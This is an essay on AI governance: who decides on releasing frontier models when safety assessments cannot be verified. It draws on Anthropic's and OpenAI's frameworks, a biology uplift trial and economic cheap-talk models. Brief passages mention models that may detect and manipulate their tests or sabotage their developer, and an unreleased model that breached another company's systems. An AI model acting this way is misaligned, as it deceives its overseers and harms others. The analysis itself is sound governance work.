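# Who decides when an AI developer's internal risk assessments cannot be independently verified

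## Who assesses model risk inside a developer, and why the assessments are hard to check

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. For example, they check whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether it might sabotage the work of the company that runs it. Employees design many of these tests, interpret the results and write down how much danger they think remains once safeguards are in place (the residual risk). Someone must then decide whether to train the model further, use it inside the company, sell access to it or hold it back.

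California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). But the company still makes the first decision about a particular model, and that decision usually falls to executives who did not run the tests and could not repeat them in the time available.

Executives are relying on an unverifiable assessment, a judgement of risk that they cannot confirm when they have to decide. This is why people argue over the *decision right*, the recognised power to make a given choice. If executives could check what the safety team tells them, they could act on the facts. Since they often cannot, who holds the decision right may change which models the company releases.

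### From test results to a decision

Risk management standardly distinguishes analysis (estimating how likely and how severe a harm is) from evaluation (judging whether that risk is acceptable). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) keeps this distinction in its survey of the field. In principle, the safety team analyses the risk and whoever holds the decision right evaluates it. In practice, whoever writes "the risk is low" is both estimating the risk and judging it acceptable, and so has already made part of the decision.

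Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, according to a researcher who helped run a large biology trial and wrote about it for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. At Anthropic, which publishes its procedure in some detail, the early evidence about a newly trained model therefore comes from tests that staff can run quickly. Many of these are benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers. Meanwhile, red-teamers on the safety team attack the model, trying to get it past its safeguards, and list the failures they find. They have a standing reason to ask for more time, because it usually makes the list longer.

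Their colleagues on the safety team have to combine all this into a view of what the model can do, who might misuse it and which safeguards would stop them. Because they will be held responsible for any danger they missed, they have reason to want a margin for error.

Product teams hold information that the safety team needs, such as how customers use the model and how a safeguard would affect them. A classifier, a separate program that screens messages for dangerous content, will also block some legitimate questions from biologists, and the product team is likely to hear the complaints. The team has an ordinary commercial interest in few false alarms and an on-time launch. Anthropic concedes that work on its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

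*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (RSP, July 2026), Anthropic's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, assigns internal specialists to assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. In one report, Anthropic described a threat, the relevant models and their current capabilities, the safeguards, and the remaining risk, in that order.

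Other employees review the draft for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and their criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans go ahead. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in electing the directors. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the danger anyway. OpenAI's assessments similarly go through an internal advisory group to its leadership.

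The chief executive and the officer have *formal authority*, the right to decide. *Real authority*, actual control over the decision, often belongs to whoever has the information. An executive facing a long technical report and a launch date may have little to go on except the specialists' conclusion, and may approve almost anything they recommend. In that case, the specialists have real authority over the decision.

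Months later, in its next Risk Report, Anthropic has to discuss noteworthy cases where its safeguards departed from its earlier description, and re-examine some decisions to use models internally between reports. This can turn up real errors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Staff can look up whether a filter ran, but it is much harder to find out, even in hindsight, whether the model was dangerous enough to need it.

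### Why the judgement resists checking

Much of an assessment is expert opinion. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a model that could "functionally substitute" for the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. No instrument measures that, so experts work with the model, or watch others do so, and judge how good its advice was. In a review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic relied mostly on such exercises to find that the model fell short of this threshold. They may have involved fewer than ten experts, with just three giving feedback on chemical weapons. An executive who doubted that feedback could hire three more experts, but their feedback would also be opinion.

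There is also no settled science to resolve disagreements over these assessments. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "lack of stable scientific consensus" about frontier AI, and the thresholds change. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research twice between April and July 2026 and admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

In other cases the evidence might well settle the matter, but readers of the public report cannot see it. Anthropic reserves the right to redact parts of a public Risk Report for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or because publishing them would be dangerous. For example, a transcript of a model giving good advice about a pathogen would be excellent evidence of risk, but nobody should publish it. People with access to the redacted material do not have this problem. At least 200 Anthropic employees see the complete report, and outside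 reviewers can look at particular parts, as METR (2026) did with the section on automated research in the February 2026 edition.

Even with access, risk estimates are hard to check because the harms are rare. Suppose the safety team puts the chance of a catastrophe from a release at 1 in 100 and the product team puts it at 1 in 1,000. The company releases the model and no catastrophe follows. The safety team gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the product team gave it 0.999, so it supports the product team's estimate over the safety team's by a factor of only about 1.01. After ten such releases with the same odds, the factor is still only about 1.1. Safeguards make the record even harder to interpret, because they may be the reason that nothing happened.

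Biological misuse fits this pattern. Past examples have generally come from research settings rather than the real world, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Even a blocked attempt doesn't show whether the model's help would have been enough for it to succeed.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. A low score on a test of a dangerous skill therefore does not show, on its own, whether the model lacks the skill or has it and did not display it. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always be able to make a strong case against sabotage by its models, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It also warns that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind risk assessments. Analysts would then have to consider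 whether a model had tampered with the evidence.

When the evidence is secret or takes expertise to interpret, the assessor knows something the executive does not. But the assessor could know little more than anyone else if the harm is rare or the model may be gaming its tests. Giving the decision to the best-informed people makes good sense in the first case but achieves less in the second.

### The same gap between executives, board and public

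Executives who cannot check the safety team's work are in turn hard for the board to check. By the time the Risk Report reaches Anthropic's board, the executives have spoken to the specialists, weighed the objections and made their decision. They therefore know more than the directors, who see the outcome with the documents attached. The directors' concern may also be the opposite of the executives'. An executive may worry that the safety team is too cautious, while a director may worry that the executive, who has to deliver revenue, is not cautious enough.

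Anthropic tries to narrow this gap by sending the internal criticism up with the report and briefing the Trust regularly. Directors and trustees can then see that specialists disagreed, but they cannot tell from this who was right.

The assessments are even harder for the public to check, since it reads a redacted version written by the company whose conduct is in question. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Anthropic also concedes that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

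Fixing one of these gaps can leave the others open. If a safety team could block a release, for instance, it would no longer have to convince executives to hold a model back, but the board and the public would still have to trust the team's assessment.

### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

A decision Anthropic made in May 2025 shows how long such a doubt can last. The company groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and ASL-3 is stricter than the preceding level, ASL-2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force that month, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. An earlier revision, from October 2024, had also required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability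 that calls for specified safeguards.

They could no longer make that case when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the activation of ASL-3 precautionary because the model's test results had improved so much that the company could not confidently rule out that it would help people with basic scientific training trying to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The new protections included tighter security and classifiers to block such help.

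Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic still did not know whether the danger had been real. It wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but that these tests were not enough to make a strong argument that the risk was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but said the results "remain ambiguous".

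It linked to a trial reported by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet without AI tools, and the other 77 people had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial tested what the models could do without that protection.

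The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together imitated building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. The researchers gave them objectives but no protocols, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who marked the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

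| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, although the one for growing cells comes close (P = 0.059). The AI group was further along at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62.

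This result does not prove that the models were safe, because the trial had little statistical power to detect a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% on the core tasks, but few people in either group succeeded. They calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Some participants barely used the models, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and more specialised biology tools have appeared since.

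The study is reasonably but not completely independent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly funded it, and staff at Anthropic and other developers helped design it. The funders had no authority over design or implementation, and the researchers registered their main measure before the participants began.

No one could have had this evidence in time for the decision, either. The researcher writing for METR recalls that the study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. He still thinks it was informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers some support, reporting that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts.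 So an assessment can become somewhat easier to check over time.

Still, the trial does not show whether Anthropic was right to activate the ASL-3 protections. When the evidence is this thin, whoever sets the burden of proof largely makes the decision. Someone who requires proof of safety before going without the protections would have activated them, while someone who requires proof of danger before imposing them would have declined, and the trial gives neither much reason to reconsider.

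### A numerical example

Economists often study disagreements like these with a simple example. The risk from a model is a number θ between 0 and 1, and before anyone runs a test, every value is equally likely (a uniform distribution). The safety team learns θ, but the decision-maker, say the chief executive, does not.

Let *a* be the strength of the safeguards that the company adopts, on the same scale, so that a higher number means more caution. The decision-maker wants the safeguards to match the risk:

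*a* = θ

The safety team wants somewhat more:

*a* = θ + *b*

Here *b* is the team's *bias*, the level of caution the team prefers minus the level the decision-maker would prefer with the same information. If θ is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1, the decision-maker's ideal is 0.4 and the team's is 0.5. A product team that wants lighter safeguards has a negative *b*. Calling a team biased in this sense is not a criticism, since the decision-maker may be wrong from society's point of view.

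The decision-maker's loss is the squared distance from the decision-maker's ideal:

loss = (*a* − θ)²

Squaring makes large mistakes count for much more than small ones. A miss of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01, and a miss of 0.2 gives a loss four times as large. The team cares about the distance from its own ideal instead, so it wants to keep (*a* − θ − *b*)² small.

A decision-maker who knew θ would set *a* equal to it and have no loss, while one with no information would do best by always choosing the midpoint, *a* = 1/2, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The safety team's advice is worth having if it brings the average loss below 1/12.

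The example assumes that the safety team knows θ exactly, which is seldom true of rare harms. It also treats caution as continuous, when many real decisions are closer to a yes-or-no choice about whether to release the model. If *a* can only be 0 (go ahead) or 1 (hold back), the decision-maker prefers to hold back when θ is above 1/2, and the team when θ is above 1/2 − *b*. With *b* at 0.1, they disagree only when θ lies between 0.4 and 0.5, which is one case in ten. In all other cases, the decision-maker loses nothing by following the team's recommendation. Anthropic's choice in May 2025 was roughly binary, and nobody could confidently say which side of the line the model was on.

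## The view that executives should decide and safety teams advise

OpenAI gives the final say over every release to its chief executive, or to someone the chief executive designates. Staff test the model and write reports. A panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the reports and makes a recommendation, which the chief executive can reject. People who favour this arrangement think the executive should decide even if the specialists know more about the model's dangers.

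### The case for one accountable person

Supporters of this view argue mainly that whether to release a model is only partly a technical question. A specialist can estimate the chance that a model will help an attacker, but the company also has to decide how much danger to accept for the sake of the model's benefits, and expertise in biology or computer security doesn't settle that.

Cybersecurity is a good example. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company's Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them with little human direction. A criminal could use this ability to break into a hospital's network, but the hospital's security staff could also use it to find and fix the same flaws first. A red-teamer who spends every day on attacks is likely to give more weight to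 the criminal's use, while a colleague who sells the model to security firms is likely to give more weight to the hospital's, and the chief executive can hear from both.

An executive can also act across the whole company. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. It also expanded its automated monitoring, which requires roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. These measures took time and resources from many teams, and a safety team that could only block releases could not have ordered them.

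Even so, OpenAI doesn't leave every decision to executives. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Supporters of executive control can accept this exception fairly easily, because a pause is urgent and reversible.

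Putting one person in charge also makes it clear who is accountable for a bad decision. If a safety team and a chief executive share the decision, each can later blame the other. The executive can point to the team's approval, and the team can reply that it only assessed the technical evidence.

This argument is weaker when the harms are rare. Suppose a chief executive overrules a correct warning that a release has a 1 in 100 chance of ending in catastrophe. Ninety-nine times out of 100, no catastrophe follows and the executive appears to have been right, while the revenue arrives straight away. Accountability deters recklessness only if somebody can recognize it before a disaster happens. The board would need to understand the risk assessment to do that, and it usually has less information than the executive.

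### OpenAI's current rules

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still contains the company's latest published rules on who decides, although OpenAI has been working on a successor. The framework covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI's announcement that day described new safeguards but no new decision rules. Two weeks later, the company applied the existing thresholds to Astra and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level, although it had said in version 2 of the framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable.

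OpenAI's later statements leave the decision rules unclear. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says a framework to codify such practices is in progress. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. This is looser than version 2, under which the SAG reviews every deployment within the framework's scope. The new wording might be a careless summary or a sign that the panel's role is changing.

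Under version 2, OpenAI first determines whether the rules apply. They cover any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless OpenAI has already addressed the corresponding risks in an earlier report. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance the frontier, even if only employees use them. It also includes significant changes such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In doubtful cases, the SAG makes the final decision. This power is small but useful because, on paper, an executive cannot keep a model away from the panel by calling it a minor update.

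Staff then run automated tests and compare the scores with levels chosen in advance. They put the results into a *Capabilities Report* for the SAG, which considers whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. A High model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model creates a new kind of threat. The SAG may decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it may ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attacks by expert red-teamers.

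This finding depends only partly on the scores, because OpenAI also asks for a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, adds that the company has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it activated its ASL-3 protections.

A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. Staff describe the safeguards in a *Safeguards Report*. They list the ways in which severe harm could come about, match each to the safeguards meant to prevent it, and assess how well those safeguards work. They also estimate the residual risk and note the limits of the evidence. The SAG then has three possible findings:

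- It is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, and recommends deployment.
- It needs further evaluation of how effective they are.
- They are not sufficient, and the company should add safeguards or deploy the model under different conditions.

OpenAI asks its Safety Advisory Group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The group also considers comparable models from other developers and how well those developers have protected them, which a red-teamer working on a single model might know little about. So the group already does some of the weighing that supporters of executive control want the chief executive to do.

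The recommendation then goes to leadership, which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. This leader accepts the residual risk and decides whether to deploy.

| Question | Who settles it under version 2 |
|---|---|
| Do the rules apply to this model? | The SAG, in doubtful cases |
| Has the model crossed a capability threshold? | The SAG |
| Are the safeguards sufficient? | The SAG assesses them and makes a recommendation |
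| Will the company release the model and accept the residual risk? | The chief executive or a designated person |
| Should that decision stand? | The board, which may reverse it |

### How much influence the advisers have

OpenAI specifies that its leaders can make decisions without the SAG's participation, so that the panel cannot "filibuster". Version 2 sets no limit on how often the panel can ask for further evaluation. The rule makes sense because the panel could otherwise veto a decision in practice by always asking for one more study. But the rule also lets leadership cut an inquiry short because the launch date has arrived.

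If leadership overruled the SAG, outsiders might never learn of it. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for deployment decisions on major releases, subject to redaction, but does not specifically commit to disclosing that the SAG recommended something else. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so they could notice if the company released a model against the SAG's advice.

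Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms and leadership may reappoint them, which OpenAI says combines continuity with fresh perspectives. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and the role is expected to rotate. If a member repeatedly annoys the chief executive, leadership can let their term lapse within a year instead of dismissing them.

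The members' interests also matter. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as a cross-functional group of company leaders, while *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) calls it a team of "internal safety leaders". A panel drawn from across the company would consider more of what an executive has to weigh. A panel of safety leaders would probably be more cautious, and its recommendations would be easier to recognise as the safety team's view.

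The SAG still has real authority over releases if the chief executive nearly always follows its recommendations, even though the chief executive keeps the formal authority. Readers cannot tell from the published rules how often the chief executive follows the SAG's recommendations.

The legal document from May 2026 leaves these arrangements in place. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document adds a duty to write down why the company considers a model's risks acceptable, informed by the SAG's recommendations, and to note foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. For example, an executive who accepted a risk because no known attack got past a certain filter would have to reconsider the decision once someone found one. Directors can check this written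 justification even when they cannot check the overall level of risk.

### What changed after 2023

The SAG was already advisory in the first version of the framework, a beta (OpenAI, 2023). The limits on what leadership could approve changed more. In the beta, staff graded each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI committed to deploy only models graded medium or below, and to continue developing only those graded high or below.

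In 2025, OpenAI dropped the low and medium grades, explaining that it hadn't been using them in practice. The test became whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Under the beta, an executive who wanted to release a model graded high would have had to dispute the grade or change the rule, but now the executive only has to disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI had a technical reason for at least part of this change. The beta called for staff to run the same tests on a model before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI later called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with a more thorough assessment of each safeguard. One weakness of the earlier approach is that a model might refuse every dangerous request in a test and still comply with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards). Examining the safeguards directly is a better way to find such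 problems, but it produces a judgement instead of the beta's grade, so whoever makes that judgement has more influence.

The beta also named a Preparedness team to do the technical work and report regularly to the SAG. In version 2, OpenAI doesn't specify which team compiles the reports. The Financial Times has since reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, a chief executive who relies on advice needs a team with the time and skill to produce it.

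### Who decides at other developers

Other large developers also keep the decision with management, though they describe it in less detail. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is the closest to OpenAI's. Staff send a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team can ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the release.

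Google DeepMind relies more on committees: the 2025 editions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* assign approval decisions to internal governance bodies and name no single executive. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a plan to give each major risk, such as cyberattacks, an owner responsible for reducing it. This makes it clear whom to ask about a particular risk, but less clear who weighs the risks together and decides on a release. Companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed since 2025.

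*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered four areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance, which includes how a company makes decisions. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The paper calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already present in the twelve frameworks.

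These low marks cover much more than decision rights, so they don't show that executives are the wrong people to decide. They also measure what companies have written down. A company might have a careful process that it hasn't published, or publish one and ignore it under pressure.

### What a biased adviser can tell an executive

An executive who relies on a safety team's advice needs useful information from people who may want a different outcome. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analyzes how much information can get through when reports are *cheap talk*, meaning that they take no money or effort to make, cannot be proved and bind nobody.

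The numerical example from the previous section illustrates their result. The executive wants safeguards of strength θ, and the safety team wants θ + *b*. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the executive believes whatever number the team reports. When the true risk is 0.4, the team reports 0.5 and gets the safeguards it wants. The executive realises this and starts subtracting 0.1 from every report. The team responds by adding 0.2, the executive subtracts 0.2, and so on. Precise reporting cannot be sustained, even though each side understands what the other is doing.

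Vaguer reports can survive. Suppose the team says only "lower risk" or "higher risk", and the boundary between them is *x*. An executive who hears "lower" knows that θ is between 0 and *x*, and does best to choose the midpoint, *x*/2. An executive who hears "higher" chooses (1 + *x*)/2. The team will use the two words honestly if it is indifferent between them when the risk is exactly *x*. Its ideal level of safeguards at that point, *x* + *b*, must therefore be halfway between the executive's two choices:

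*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2]

Solving this gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*. When *b* is 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3, and the executive chooses safeguards of 0.15 or 0.65.

If the true risk is 0.25, the team wants safeguards of 0.35. Telling the truth gets it 0.15, which is 0.20 too low, while exaggerating gets it 0.65, which is 0.30 too high. The team would like to exaggerate a little, but it can only exaggerate a lot, so it does better by telling the truth.

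The executive's average loss follows from the widths of the two categories. Within a category of width *w*, the average squared error is *w*²/12. The risk falls in that category with probability *w*, so the category adds *w*³/12 to the total:

0.3³/12 + 0.7³/12 ≈ 0.002 + 0.029 = 0.031

With no advice at all, the loss would be about 0.083. A report of just two words removes more than half of it.

A team with a smaller bias can use more categories. The same indifference condition makes each category 4*b* wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width *w*, then *N* categories fill the range from 0 to 1 when

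*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

The width *w* has to be positive, so *N* can be no larger than the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. With that many categories, the executive's expected loss is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3

| Bias *b* | Most categories possible | Executive's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 |

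When *b* is 0.3, the boundary between two categories would have to be at ½ − 0.6, or −0.1, which is impossible. The team would call almost any risk "higher", so the executive learns nothing and chooses the midpoint every time. This happens whenever *b* is 0.25 or more.

The figures in the table are also the best the two sides can achieve. In another stable outcome, the executive ignores the team, and the team, expecting this, says nothing useful.

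### What the model implies for advisory panels

A cautious team's warnings are less precise than its reassurances. In the two-category case, "lower risk" means between 0 and 0.3, while "higher risk" covers everything from 0.3 to 1. An executive who hears "higher risk" therefore cannot tell a moderate danger from an extreme one. A product team that wants lighter safeguards gives vague reassurances and precise warnings, so an executive should take notice when it asks for a delay.

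The safety team suffers from this too. Its average loss is the executive's loss plus *b*², or about 0.041 when *b* is 0.1. If it could commit itself to reporting the exact truth, its loss would fall to 0.01. So a team that exaggerates for good reasons can end up with worse safeguards, by its own standards, than a team the executive trusts completely.

The model partly supports letting leadership choose its own advisers. Cutting the bias from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly halves the executive's loss, because advisers who want nearly the same thing as the executive have less reason to distort their reports. But this loss is measured against the executive's own preferences. If the executive is less cautious than the public would want, like-minded advisers mainly help the executive carry out the wrong policy more accurately. How reassuring a leadership-appointed SAG should be therefore depends on whether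 the chief executive is cautious enough.

An executive can also consult people with opposing biases. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended Crawford and Sobel's model to two experts who report in turn. They found that consulting both always helps when their biases point in opposite directions and never helps when they point in the same direction. This is perhaps the best theoretical support for giving the decision to someone above both the safety and product teams.

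In this model, however, if the executive handed the decision to the safety team, the executive's loss would be *b*², or 0.01 when *b* is 0.1, which is about a third of the loss from deciding on the team's advice.

Real assessments differ from the model in ways that mostly support having safety teams advise rather than decide. A Safeguards Report contains test results that another employee could reproduce, so only part of it cannot be checked. The model applies best to the final judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

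Many decisions are also closer to yes or no, which makes coarse advice much less of a handicap. In the yes-or-no version of the example, a team with a bias of 0.3 recommends holding the model back whenever θ is above 0.2, while the executive would do so only above 0.5. The recommendation tells the executive that the risk is between 0.2 and 1. The average risk in that range is 0.6, which is above the executive's own threshold, so the executive does best to follow the advice. The advice is therefore useful here, although the same bias made it worthless when the executive was choosing a strength of safeguards. The executive will hold back models with a risk between 0.2 and 0.5, which a fully informed executive would have released, but will never release one that a fully informed executive would have held back.

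### Repeated dealings and reputation

Crawford and Sobel's adviser gives advice once. A safety team advises on one model after another, so it has a reputation to protect.

Suppose the executive takes the team's numbers at face value until it is caught exaggerating, and afterwards treats its reports as no better than the two-category kind. With *b* at 0.1, a single exaggeration gains the team 0.01. Losing the executive's trust costs it about 0.031 on every later decision. If an exaggeration always came to light, the loss of trust on even one later decision would outweigh the gain. If it comes to light with probability *p*, and the team stands to lose its influence over ten later decisions, honesty pays when

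10 × *p* × 0.031 > 0.01

That requires *p* to be above about 3%. Some claims easily meet this condition. If a red-teamer reports that a particular jailbreak gets past a classifier, a colleague can try it that afternoon. Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe are much harder to check. Ten uneventful releases barely help the executive tell an estimate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000, so a team that inflated its estimate tenfold would probably not be caught.

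An adviser's good record on claims that others can check doesn't guarantee honesty about claims they can't. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel studied an adviser whose motives the listener doesn't know. He found that a hostile adviser may tell the truth for some time to build trust, then mislead the listener when the stakes are high enough. Few people on a safety team are likely to be hostile, but the same reasoning applies to a product manager who is candid about small faults and plays down a large one just before a major launch.

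Reputation can also discourage honest warnings. If a team correctly reports a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, it will seem to have raised a false alarm 99 times out of 100. An executive who judges advisers by whether their warnings come true will gradually stop listening to accurate advisers, and advisers who want to keep their influence will learn to warn only in the most obvious cases. SAG members on one-year terms have particular reason to worry, because they have little time to build a record before leadership decides whether to reappoint them.

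An executive could reduce the problem by asking advisers for forecasts that can soon be checked, such as how many working jailbreaks outside testers will find in the first month after a release. Over a year or two, the results would show which advisers tend to overstate or understate risks, and the executive could adjust for this tendency when the same advisers estimate the chance of something much worse.

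## The view that a safety team should be able to block a release

A chief executive who knows exactly how far to trust each adviser can still release a model against their advice. Some people think this leaves too much of the decision to one person, and want the specialists who assess a model's dangers, or an officer responsible for their work, to be able to block a release the chief executive favours.

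The best argument for this view is that wrongly blocking a release is much easier to undo than wrongly allowing one. If a safety team wrongly blocks a model, customers wait and the company loses revenue, but it can release the model a month later when better evidence arrives. If an executive wrongly overrules the team, the harm may happen before anyone learns who was right. The executive is also responsible for revenue, and can easily find a reason to discount a warning that nobody can prove.

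### What it means to block a release

A safety team could have any of several powers over a release. With *full control*, it would decide whether to release the model and on what terms. With a *veto*, it could stop a release but not order one. *Joint approval* requires two or more people to agree, which gives each a veto and makes them all answerable for the release. A *power to delay* would only let the team insist on more tests or time before someone else decides.

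The proposal closest to full control is in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They would give an independent board the final decision on whether a developer may use a model internally. They expect developers to use their most capable models inside the company first, where outsiders cannot see the risks. They also suggest that a government agency could veto some decisions when national security is at stake.

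Anthropic uses joint approval for its own models to promote accountability inside and outside the company. Microsoft and OpenAI also adopted a form of it when they set up a joint safety board to approve their most capable models.

Executives can accept a power to delay a release more easily than a power to block it, because they keep the final decision. The 2025 version of Anthropic's RSP let the Responsible Scaling Officer alone demand full testing of a model that didn't otherwise require it. If a model fell just short of a capability threshold, the officer could also limit further training until the ASL-3 protections were ready.

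In practice, these powers overlap. A delay with no time limit amounts to a veto, and a team that can set conditions for lifting its veto has considerable control over the safeguards.

### Delegation compared with advice

Dessein (2002) found in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a superior does better by delegating a decision to a well-informed subordinate than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest between them is not too large compared with the superior's uncertainty.

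In the numerical example, a safety team that controls the decision sets the safeguards at its own ideal, θ + *b*, whatever the risk. The executive's ideal is θ, so the safeguards are always off by *b* and the executive's loss is always *b*². An executive who keeps the decision avoids this bias but has to rely on the vague categories that the team can credibly report through cheap talk.

| Bias *b* | Executive's loss when deciding on the team's advice | Executive's loss when the team decides |
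|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

When the bias is small, the executive does better with precisely chosen safeguards that are slightly too strong than with safeguards aimed at the right level using poor information. When *b* is 0.3, the team's advice is worthless, but letting the team decide is slightly worse for the executive than deciding without it. The two options are equally good when *b*² is 1/12, or *b* is about 0.289.

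In this example, an executive who finds the team's advice useful would do even better to let the team decide. With *N* categories, the executive's loss from deciding on advice includes the term *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. This term equals *b*², the loss from delegating, when there are two categories, and it grows with *N*.

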